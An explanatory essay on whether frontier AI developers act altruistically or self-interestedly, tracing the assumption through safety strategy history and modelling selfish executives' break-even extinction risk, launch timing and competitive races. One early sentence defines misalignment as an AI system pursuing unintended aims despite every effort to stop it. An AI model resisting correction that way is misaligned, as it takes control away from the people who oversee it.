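# Self-interested AI developers and AI safety strategy

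## Who has assumed that AI developers are altruistic, and why?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Much of it depends on a handful of companies. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The *safety community* consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and company staff who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. The two groups overlap. For example, Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, was arguing with safety researchers about such catastrophes years before the company existed.

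A developer's character matters differently to each kind of catastrophe. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and a sufficiently capable system might keep pursuing them despite every effort to stop it. No ordinary company wants a misaligned system, so a kind company and a greedy one will differ mainly in how much they spend to avoid building one. Misuse is deliberate harm done with a system that works as designed, for example by getting its help with a new pathogen. Its victims are mostly people outside the company. A third worry is that a government, a company or a few people inside one will use AI to seize power over everyone else, which the developer's own leaders might want.

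Reducing these risks can require large sacrifices from a developer, such as holding back a finished model, using scarce computing power for tests, helping a rival, or stopping development. Many people who plan for AI safety have counted on at least the leading developers to make such sacrifices for humanity's sake, though they have seldom said so outright. Critics argue that planners should expect developers to put their own wealth, power or survival first.

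### Motive, incentive and conduct

Debates about whether AI companies are "good" tend to conflate people's motives, companies' incentives, and companies' behaviour. A chief executive might fear human extinction while her investors expect growth and her rivals release new models every few months. If her company delays a model by eight weeks, the reason might be her fear, a lawyer's worry about a lawsuit, or bugs. She might also be sincere and still run a company that hurries, because the board would replace anyone who didn't. Strictly speaking, only people have motives, so "altruistic developer" is shorthand for an organisation that reliably acts in a certain way, whatever mix of personal motives and internal rules makes it do so.

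A little arithmetic makes the terms exact. Suppose that a safeguard costs a developer C, and that it lowers by p the probability of an accident that would cost the developer L and everyone else H. Let w be the weight that the developer gives to a dollar of other people's loss, against a dollar of its own. It will pay for the safeguard if

p × (L + w × H) > C.

Suppose the safeguard costs $50 million and reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the company $2 billion and the rest of the world $100 billion. If w is zero, the company counts only its own expected saving of $20 million and does not pay for the safeguard. The expected saving to outsiders is $1 billion, so the company pays if w is above 0.03.

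An *altruistic developer* gives others' welfare enough weight, w, that it will give up substantial profit, power or speed to reduce risks to them. A *self-interested developer* reduces a risk only as far as doing so serves its own wealth, power, standing or survival. Its leaders may prefer that strangers live, other things being equal, but w is too small for the developer to give up anything for their sake. A *malevolent actor* gives others' welfare zero or negative weight, and if w is negative, it may even spend money to harm them. These are points on a scale, and a real company may fall between them or move along it.

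As the example shows, a developer needs very little altruism to behave well when the harm to outsiders is enormous, because it only has to weigh other people's losses at a few percent of its own. A company with w at zero would make the same purchase if the law made it pay a little over 3 percent of the outside damage. To an outside observer, the purchase is therefore weak evidence of motive.

### Where the assumption enters a plan

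Hardly anyone writes "developers are altruistic" as a premise. It comes in through the steps that a plan needs somebody to take.

One familiar plan is for the most cautious developer to also be the most advanced, so that it can use the months before its rivals catch up to study its models and make them safe. That works only if the company uses its lead for safety just when the lead would be most profitable. Other plans rely on a *voluntary safety policy*, meaning a company's own published rules on testing and safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company can change these rules, so something else, such as its leaders' convictions or outside pressure, has to hold it to them. Still other plans rely on showing executives good evidence of danger and expecting them to slow down. This makes sense if the executives don't know about the danger, but it does much less to sway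 an executive who already knows the odds and accepts them because most of the loss would fall on others.

All of these appear in the strategy that Holden Karnofsky, a leading funder of AI safety work, set out in 2023. He called it a playbook rather than a plan because he thought the world had some chance of avoiding disaster anyway and that several kinds of work could each improve the odds. It consisted of research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI lab, and security against the theft of models. He hoped that cautious actors would come to outnumber and restrain incautious ones, partly because research into threats would make some incautious actors more cautious. A careful lab with a lead of several months might use its own AI systems to do alignment research on a very large scale.

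Karnofsky assumed that some AI developers are altruistic and that the safety community can tell which. He did not assume this of most developers, and wrote that most of the people pushing AI forward either did not believe in existential risk or did not care about it. His standards could work without every company being altruistic, since a few might sign up from good intentions and others because they expected regulation or wanted good publicity. He needed altruism for the careful lab. He warned that a lab can do practically unlimited harm, and that until its systems are truly dangerous its leaders can always argue that they must race now in order to do good later. He knew of no failsafe way to judge whom to trust, but thought that outsiders could get it roughly right. He also disclosed that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic.

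### How the assumption arose

Ten years earlier, the same circle had argued about strategy before there was any frontier company to trust. On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met two members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to make superhuman AI safe: Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, and Luke Muehlhauser, its director. Karnofsky brought Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Amodei, who was doing postdoctoral work in biophysics. According to MIRI (2014), one of their disagreements was that Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety and take useful action, while Yudkowsky thought it hard.

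The transcript of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records the reasons for this assumption. Karnofsky hypothesised that people tend to cooperate seriously once they recognise a technology as dangerous. He wanted MIRI to convince AI researchers that the danger was real, so that they would take care and work on the problem, and he did not think it very hard to get powerful people to back a technology with implications for national security. Amodei pointed to official bodies that already took remote dangers seriously, such as NASA with asteroids and the US military's research agency DARPA, which he believed had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. He guessed that Google might build a system with something like human vision within ten or twenty years. When Yudkowsky imagined Google releasing programs that had evolved in an opaque "soup",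 Amodei replied that Google probably wouldn't, for reasons of good design rather than safety.

Yudkowsky never had much hope that he could make "a random AGI project" safe by handing it research results when it was close to disaster. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He thought safety had to be built in from the start, by a project far more worried than any he could see. In his account, researchers first look for an algorithm that works, and if its internals are hard to understand, they give up on understanding them and use it anyway.

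These people mostly discussed whether researchers and officials would understand the danger and be able to do something about it, and said little about greed. Motives came up chiefly in Karnofsky's milder complaint that academics lacked "cause neutrality", the readiness to choose a problem by how much good solving it would do. He expected the other problems to be resolved if academics became cause neutral. Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic about competence, but his plan also required a developer with the right concerns, which he expected to have to assemble. This was a fairly natural view in 2013, when there was no large AGI business to profit from.

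The founders of OpenAI made altruism an explicit purpose. OpenAI (2015) argued in its founding announcement that, because nobody could say when human-level AI would arrive, the world would need a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". That is nearly the definition of an altruistic developer. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, and its founders said that freedom from financial obligations would let it focus on human benefit. Its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, repeat that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and add that it aimed to help the world build safe AI. The day after the launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the OpenAI website as wanting AI spread as broadly "as is possible safely". The copy of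 the announcement now on the site omits the word "safely".

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The pledge is a clear case of the altruistic assumption, since the company would have to give up its chance to build AGI first just as AGI came within reach. OpenAI would, however, have judged for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and the details were left to case-by-case agreements. The Charter also explained that OpenAI was competing because advocacy alone would not be enough and it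 had to be at the cutting edge. The promise to step aside is missing from the company principles that Altman (2026) set out as chief executive in *Our principles*. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) noted the omission, although the Charter itself stayed on OpenAI's website.

OpenAI's early plans relied on an altruistic aim and on a structure to protect that aim from financial pressure. The company capped the returns that investors could earn. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap was meant to remove the incentive to capture value without limit and so risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Leaders who were sure that their motives would hold under any pressure would have had less need for such a cap.

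Amodei worked at OpenAI in those years. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends the AI leaders' sincerity, quoting a 2017 interview in which Amodei worried about an arms race among developers. Amodei asked whether organisations that arrived late could be made to cooperate on safety once they saw how powerful AI was, and answered, "My hope is that we can." That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to executives that OpenAI build a coalition of AI labs, which might eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander reproduces, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company would raise money and win. If Hedley's memory is right, people inside OpenAI already disagreed about the assumption of altruism that its founders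 had announced.

Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they did so because the effects of AI might rival those of the industrial and scientific revolutions, might begin within a decade, and might not be good. To conclude from this that they should build AI themselves, they also had to assume that a developer who takes the danger seriously will do better at or near the frontier than whoever would otherwise be there. One commenter in an online discussion of the statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, relayed an unnamed employee's account of the company's policy, which was to stay close enough to the front for its safety research to be relevant but far enough behind to avoid speeding up the race. This is hearsay, and the same commenter doubted that the company was keeping to the policy. A developer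 following it would have to be able to lead and still choose not to, which is a lot to expect.

### Arguments that start from the bottom line

Others were hopeful about companies without assuming they were altruistic. In a 2018 talk to an effective altruism conference, later published as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019), the governance researcher Jade Leung argued that states were badly placed to lead AI governance in its early stages because their laws treat technology as fixed while it changes, they have little expertise, and their authority stops at the border. Leung argued that companies have the expertise and already work across borders, and said that to expect them to use these advantages well, listeners need only believe that firms look after their bottom line.

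She gave several reasons why firms' financial interests might favor reducing harm. Firms that ignore regulation until it arrives end up with rules that cost them more, so they have a reason to reduce harms before a legislature acts. Public and employee backlash against some uses of AI had recently pushed Google, Amazon and Microsoft to respond. Firms also depend on functioning markets and, in the extreme case, on the world's continued existence. One of her precedents was the companies that make DNA to order, which voluntarily began screening orders for malicious purposes. Screening became US policy a couple of years after most of the American companies had adopted it.

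One weakness in this argument is that fear of regulation restrains a company only if the company expects regulators to act. Leung objected that states either clamp down too early out of fear or do too little too late, and a company that expects too little too late has little reason to behave well in advance. She did not claim that companies were sufficient. She wanted outside bodies to monitor compliance, and she said in answer to a question that some companies do not care and can get away with it. She argued for letting self-interested developers lead, provided that somebody else keeps it in their interest to behave well.

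The fullest early treatment, and the one that relies most openly on good motives, is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), three researchers at OpenAI. They started from the economics of product safety. Most industries have reasons to take care because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators step in. The three thought these incentives were weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is. Some harms also fall on people who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes, and a company saves little by preventing losses it won't bear. Care also takes time and money, and if being first to market is valuable, delay may be the largest cost. They granted that first-mover advantages might turn out to be weak, and offered their analysis for the more pessimistic cases.

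Askell and colleagues also believed that many AI companies would like to keep risks close to the level that is best for society, but don't because they fear losing ground to less careful rivals. On that view, irresponsible development is a collective action problem, because each company would be happier if all took care but none wants to be the only one. Askell and colleagues named five factors that make cooperation more likely: high trust between developers, high shared gains if all cooperate, low exposure for a company that cooperates alone, low advantage for one that exploits the others' cooperation, and high shared losses if nobody cooperates.

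A game with two companies shows how the factors work and where altruism comes in. Each company can take care or cut corners. With invented numbers, suppose a company values the outcome at 10 if both take care, 8 if only it cuts corners, 4 if both cut corners, and 0 if only it takes care and it loses the market. If it believes the other will take care with probability q, it values taking care at 10q and cutting corners at 8q + 4(1 − q). Taking care is the better choice when q is above two-thirds. Trust raises q. The threshold drops to one-half if a company that takes care alone gets 2 instead of 0 (lower exposure), or if mutual corner-cutting is worth 2 instead of 4 (a worse shared loss).

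If the 8 is changed to 12, a company does best by cutting corners while its rival is careful. Taking care is then the worse choice at every q, and no amount of trust will help. For trust to help, something has to keep that number below 10, such as a law, the fear of a shared disaster, or company leaders' concern for other people. The 2019 argument assumes that it stays below 10 because many companies want near-optimal safety. If that is true, the proposed remedies look well chosen: correcting false beliefs about what rivals are doing, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to oversight, and rewarding those who keep to high standards.

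For much of their analysis, the three nevertheless treated companies as if they cared only about profit. They called this a kind of worst case and did not find it plausible, since companies consist of human beings who care about what their products do to others. They held that motives other than profit will generally push towards responsible development and rarely against it. This is surely right about guilt, sympathy and professional pride, but less obviously right about ambition, rivalry or the wish to be first, which can make an executive run risks that someone seeking only profit would refuse. They also warned that treating companies as driven by profit can be self-fulfilling, and so can add to the problem that this simplification is meant to help solve.

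## Would a purely selfish developer risk a catastrophe that would kill him too?

In the safeguard example, a company with no concern for outsiders skipped a precaution because most of the loss would have fallen on other people. Extinction looks different, because the people who run the company would die too. One might therefore object that there is no need to worry about developers' motives at all. Passengers don't need their pilot to care about them, because he is on the plane too, and an executive who builds an uncontrollable AI is in the same position. He can't use his money if he is dead, and he presumably has a family he wants to keep alive.

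The objection is stronger when we count the executive's own costs and benefits rather than the company's. Suppose again that $50 million buys a one-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe, this time one that would kill everyone. An executive who owns 2 percent of the company bears only $1 million of the cost but gets the full benefit to his own chance of survival. For a billionaire who wants to live, that is cheap. By this reasoning, even a wholly selfish executive would spend heavily to prevent extinction.

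But he might also expect advanced AI to lengthen his life, perhaps by centuries. If so, he has to weigh the risk that building it kills him soon against the near certainty of dying of old age without it.

### The break-even risk

Let V0 be the value of his remaining life without advanced AI, V1 its value with advanced AI, and p the chance that launching the AI kills him at once. If nothing else matters to him, he prefers launching to never launching when

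(1 − p) × V1 > V0,

which means when p is below 1 − V0/V1. Suppose he has 40 years left without AI and would have 400 with it, because it would cure the diseases of old age. If every year counts equally, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/400, or 90 percent.

Few people would take that bet, partly because most of us care more about next year than about a year three centuries away. Economists represent this preference with a discount rate. At 2 percent a year, 40 years of life are worth 27.4 undiscounted years and 400 years are worth 50, so the break-even risk is about 45 percent. At 5 percent, the values are 17.2 and 20, and the break-even risk is about 14 percent. The break-even risk falls because the 360 extra years all come after the fortieth, when a steep discount rate makes them worth very little.

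The break-even risk is just as sensitive to other assumptions. In the 2 percent case, it falls from 45 to 29 percent if a successful AI has only an even chance of extending his life. It rises to 73 percent if a successful AI would certainly extend his life and also make each year twice as good. The break-even risk is also higher for older men. At a 5 percent discount rate, it is 48 percent for a man with 15 years left and 7 percent for a man with 55. Nobody knows which of these numbers describes a given executive, but most are far above any extinction risk the public would knowingly accept.

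The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same calculation with a larger benefit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average, instead of the roughly 40 that the average person now has left. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk that everyone dies is below 97 percent. If AI would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

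He is writing about what would be best for everyone now alive, leaving out future generations. Each living person faces roughly the same gamble, so a kind planner who counts only the living will get the same answer as a selfish person of average age. A willingness to run a large risk of extinction is therefore not, by itself, good evidence of selfishness.

### Wealth against longer life

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), helps answer whether money alone would tempt a selfish person to take such a risk. It examines how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In its first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of ending the world. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. This ratio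 rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Society should keep using the AI until the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

How long society should run the AI depends on how fast people tire of extra consumption. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. In that case, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction instead has a ceiling, as it does with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a standard value in economics, society should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having run a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society shouldn't run the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

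In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk at the moment it adopts the AI. With the same coefficient of 2, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1 percent. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. Extra years of life are in the same units as the risk of death, as Jones puts it, and people don't tire of them as they do of extra consumption.

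Jones assumes a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. The planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each individual faces the same odds either way. Jones's results are therefore a reasonable guide to selfish people too, and for the rich they partly support the objection. Under the coefficient of 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average values a year of life at 69 times his yearly consumption. He should accept at most about a one in 700 risk of death to raise that consumption by 10 percent, so a rich developer who only wants to be richer should be very careful. Jones leaves out fame, power and the pleasure of winning, all of which might tempt a rich man more than money does.

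### The option to wait

A developer can usually launch later instead of choosing only between launching now and never launching, and this changes the answer a great deal. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and another year of safety work would cut it to 16 percent. A selfish developer with a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year should wait, because his chance of surviving is 80 percent if he launches now and 0.975 × 0.84, or about 82 percent, if he waits. If the year's work would only cut the risk to 19 percent, waiting would give him about a 79 percent chance of surviving, so he should launch now. Roughly, he should keep delaying as long as delay cuts the risk by more percentage points than his own chance of dying in the meantime. A developer whose break-even risk is 90 percent may therefore have good selfish reasons not to launch when the risk is 20 percent.

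Bostrom gives a formula for this. Let m0 be a person's yearly death rate now, m1 the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

For Bostrom's average person, m0 is 2.5 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, he should wait about nine years and launch at 19 percent. If it halves every year, he should wait about four years and launch at 3 percent. If it falls by only a fiftieth each year, he should launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) proves that when safety work achieves nothing, slower development increases the total danger, because the world spends longer at each hazardous level of capability.

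The 2.5 percent figure is an average over people of all ages, and it doesn't fit most AI executives. A healthy 40-year-old in a rich country has perhaps a 0.25 percent chance of dying in the next year. The table uses Bostrom's formulas to show the risk at which the average person and the healthy 40-year-old should each stop waiting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Average person, no discounting | Average person, 3% discounting, life with AI twice as good | Healthy 40-year-old, no discounting | Healthy 40-year-old, 3% discounting, life with AI twice as good |
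|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | 53% | 8% | 33% |
| 10% | 19% | 25% | 2% | 12% |
| 50% | 3% | 5% | 0.3% | 2% |

A selfish 40-year-old who only wants to live as long as possible should be very patient about developing AI, at least until he gets older. He becomes much less patient if he expects life after AI to be far better and dislikes waiting for it. So for a middle-aged developer, eagerness for that better life is a more dangerous selfish motive than fear of death.

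Jones's models don't include the option of waiting, though he noted that it might be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024) added the option of pausing to these models in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. According to a correction in August 2025, an error made the code miss the best answer in places, and pausing is sometimes the best choice after all.

In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety work goes fastest just after the dangerous system is built, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. He advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. He finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. He also observes that any lead is now only a few months long. A selfish developer would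 have reason to pause before full deployment, provided he believed the tests might save his life.

Bostrom points out that the best launch date differs from person to person. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and the poor and miserable have less to lose, so their best date is earlier than that of the young and comfortable. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that the paper leaves out other factors that matter to the overall choice.

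In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so his objection can't be attributed to having decades to spare. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter expected people to quote the calculation as a vague argument for speed, although it assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the standpoint all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. The criticism seems right about how people will use the paper, but it doesn't reduce the paper's value as a guide to what a self-interested person would want.

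### People who make the argument openly

The forum post *Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023) opens by stating that its writer wants to balance caution and recklessness so that AGI arrives at the last possible moment at which he and the people close to him can still avoid dying. He wants as much safety work as his family's life expectancy allows, but by late 2023 he was worried that governments were becoming so cautious that a pause might never end.

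He had never met anyone else who expressed this view, and when he raised it at meetings of people interested in AI risk, he thought they reacted with suspicion or hostility. He also thought it fitted how most people behave, since they value their own lives and their families' far above those of strangers, let alone people not yet born. If people suffer for admitting to the view, he reasoned, many may hold it secretly, and some may have hidden it even from themselves. That is possible, but he would also have heard no one else express the view if hardly anyone held it.

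The motive exists outside that one post. People in the safety community have heard others give it as their reason for wanting faster progress. Some in the community find it appalling to risk everyone else's life in pursuit of immortality, but give a little credit to those who admit that this is their motive.

Several replies to *Saying the quiet part out loud* accepted the selfish aim but disputed the conclusion. One commenter thought AGI was already so close that a person would improve his own odds more by making it safe than by speeding it up. This reasoning follows the earlier rule about waiting. Others suggested cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of later revival, which would let a dying person wait for a safer AI. The post's writer thought cryonics had only a few percent chance of working and would be hard to sell to relatives.

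Another commenter rejected the aim, and believed that most decent people would give their lives to save their civilisation. In a further reply, a commenter questioned how much the distant future is worth in this calculation. If human values will eventually drift into something alien anyway, aligning the first powerful AI only postpones that loss, and curing ageing for people now alive becomes comparably important. That would bring the altruistic answer closer to the selfish one. But the argument holds only if the drift is both likely and bad, and a person who wants to live for centuries has an obvious motive to accept it.

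### Why executives go ahead

The calculations so far assume an executive who knows the risk and weighs it calmly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that many executives fit this description. They believe that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, including the people who built it. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they give their explanation of why people are trying to build one anyway.

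Their first, cynical answer is that one developer's choice barely affects his chance of dying. An engineer at OpenAI may think that his company will destroy the world whether or not he works there, and that if it closed, Google would do it instead. He might as well take the salary and the chance of being on the winning side. The supplement quotes Elon Musk, who said in 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". He thought the result would probably be good for humanity, but said that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it.

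This kind of fatalism greatly raises the break-even risk. A man who is sure that somebody else will end the world in ten years has ten years to lose instead of forty. At a 5 percent discount rate, his break-even risk rises from 14 to 61 percent. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents a more general model in which the prospect of extinction makes people impatient, and so weakens their incentive to prevent it. Fatalism raises a developer's break-even risk even if competition leaves him more control over the outcome than he believes.

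Yudkowsky and Soares think the cynical answer is overdone. They put more weight on ordinary error, and give examples of inventors who harmed themselves. The rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe.

They suggest several reasons AI executives might make the same mistake. One is that people in the field have grown used to enormous risks. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, while bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious structural failure below one in 100,000 over fifty years. Another is that optimists are more likely to become founders. According to the supplement, some people already expected alignment to be really hard in 2015, but none of them founded OpenAI.

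Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some executives don't quite believe what they say. Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman said that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think someone picturing his own friends dead would talk like that, and believe he was more likely repeating an exciting idea that made him sound visionary. They also doubt that fear of China explains why people entered the race, because nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began.

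The two admit that much of this is guesswork about other people's minds, although they spoke to many of the founders beforehand. They are also certain that the danger is extreme, so an executive who thinks it moderate will seem deluded to them even if he has considered it carefully. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe doesn't reveal his motives. That range is below the 45 percent that a selfish man would accept at a 2 percent discount rate, but only its lower end is below the 14 percent he would accept at 5 percent. An altruist who thinks the danger would be greater without him might also give the same estimate.

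Still, the supplement shows a weakness in the objection from self-preservation, which is that the instinct protects people only from dangers they believe in. If a developer thinks the risk is 5 percent when it is really 50, he will launch when waiting would serve his own interests better, and an altruist with the same false belief would launch too.

### Which risks a developer bears himself

A developer who loses control of an AI that then kills everyone will die too. Even a selfish developer therefore has a reason to fund alignment research and to delay a launch while the research is going well. But because he counts only the loss of his own life, he will do far less for safety than the rest of humanity would want.

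*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a way to measure the gap between the launch risk a selfish developer would accept and the level that is best for humanity's survival. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI, and the risk of launching AI falls by a tenth each year. To give humanity the best chance of surviving, a developer should wait until the launch risk is down to about 1 percent. Bostrom's average person, concerned only with his own survival, launches when the risk is still 19 percent, because his yearly chance of dying from other causes is much higher than humanity's yearly chance of extinction.

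Binder concluded that publishing a new safety technique could increase the danger. If the technique cuts the risk from 30 to 15 percent, a selfish developer may decide that the risk is now low enough for him to launch, although humanity would do far better to wait. But publication increases the danger only if, without the technique, he would have waited until the risk fell below 15 percent, or somebody more careful would have launched first. If he would have launched a few years later at 19 percent, the technique still helps.

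Counting people who are not yet born widens the gap, since a selfish developer gives their loss no weight. Concern for them doesn't favour caution in every model. When Jones gives future generations more weight, the risk he finds acceptable for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too. But Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, and someone who cares about the whole future has a strong reason to wait until the risk is lower.

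Self-preservation gives a selfish developer even less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would leave him alive. Suppose somebody uses his AI to make a pathogen that kills 80 million people, about one percent of humanity. A random person would have a one percent chance of dying, and a rich executive with early warning and good doctors would probably have less. He may even hope to gain from a seizure of power. For harms like these, the safeguard example with w at zero applies again.

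## Does competition make motives irrelevant?

A selfish developer who would do best to wait nine years can wait only if nobody else launches first. Competition can also change the decision about the $50 million safeguard. Suppose the safeguard takes six months to install, and a competitor without it would take over the market in that time. The careful company would then prevent few accidents, because most people would be using the competitor's system. In the inequality p × (L + w × H) > C, p falls to nearly zero, so the company skips the safeguard even if w is 1, meaning that it cares about strangers as much as itself.

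Competition can make good people act like selfish ones. Askell and colleagues feared this would happen to companies that want to be careful but can't risk falling behind. A stronger version of the argument is that planners can ignore developers' motives, because competition will produce the same conduct whatever those motives are.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the probability of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

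Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The easiest case to follow is one where every team knows everyone's capability. Say the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team and enmity is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 0.3 chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3. If the leader were any safer, the second team would overtake it. In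 general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), again up to 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. The table applies the formulas to a case where μ is 2, so the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

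| What teams know | Risk with two teams, enmity 1 | Risk with five teams, enmity 1 | Risk with two teams, enmity 0.5 | Risk with five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that a disaster also becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions, while a leader that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to. Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, if capability counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take chances, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

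None of these teams wants a disaster, yet with five hostile teams a disaster is more likely than not. That supports the structural argument. But enmity depends partly on motive, and with two informed teams, halving it roughly halves the risk. Enmity doesn't correspond closely to selfishness. A man who mostly wants to live for centuries should have low enmity, since a rival's AI would cure his ageing just as well as his own would. An altruist who is sure that the rival would abuse its power has high enmity, as does anyone who can't bear to come second.

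Teams in the model also can't quit. In the example with a lead of 0.3, the second team is going to lose anyway, and its prospects are worth 0.3 to it. If it could convincingly drop out of a two-team race, the leader would have no rival and would take every precaution, raising that value to 0.5. By this reasoning, OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI would make sense even for a fairly selfish trailing team, as long as it didn't hate losing too much and its rival believed the promise. With more than two teams, one team's exit helps less because the others are still racing.

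### The most reckless player sets the standard

The economist Mattias Polborn reached a starker result with a different model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each player decides how loosely to restrict its own version of a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, which improves the player's chance of winning a prize. But if even one player goes past a threshold that no one knows, a catastrophe hits them all. Players may differ in π, the value they place on winning, relative to a loss of 1 in a catastrophe.

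Polborn proves that in any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) all players choose the same level of restriction, even if they value safety very differently. If one company's AI is more tightly restricted than its rival's, the rival's AI already determines how much danger the world is in, so the careful company can loosen its restrictions to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding danger. It will do so if it places any value on winning. The common level is stable only if the player with the highest π doesn't want to loosen further. If everyone else became more cautious but still cared a little about winning, the outcome would stay the same.

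This reasoning applies to every player except one whose π is zero. Polborn's example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, who feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the oceans. Compton recalled thinking that slavery under the Nazis would be better than any chance of ending mankind, though he later accepted a risk of about three in a million.

For the case in which danger rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn gives a formula for the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium:

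risk = 1 / (1 + [N² / (N − 1)] × (1 + π/N) / (α × π)).

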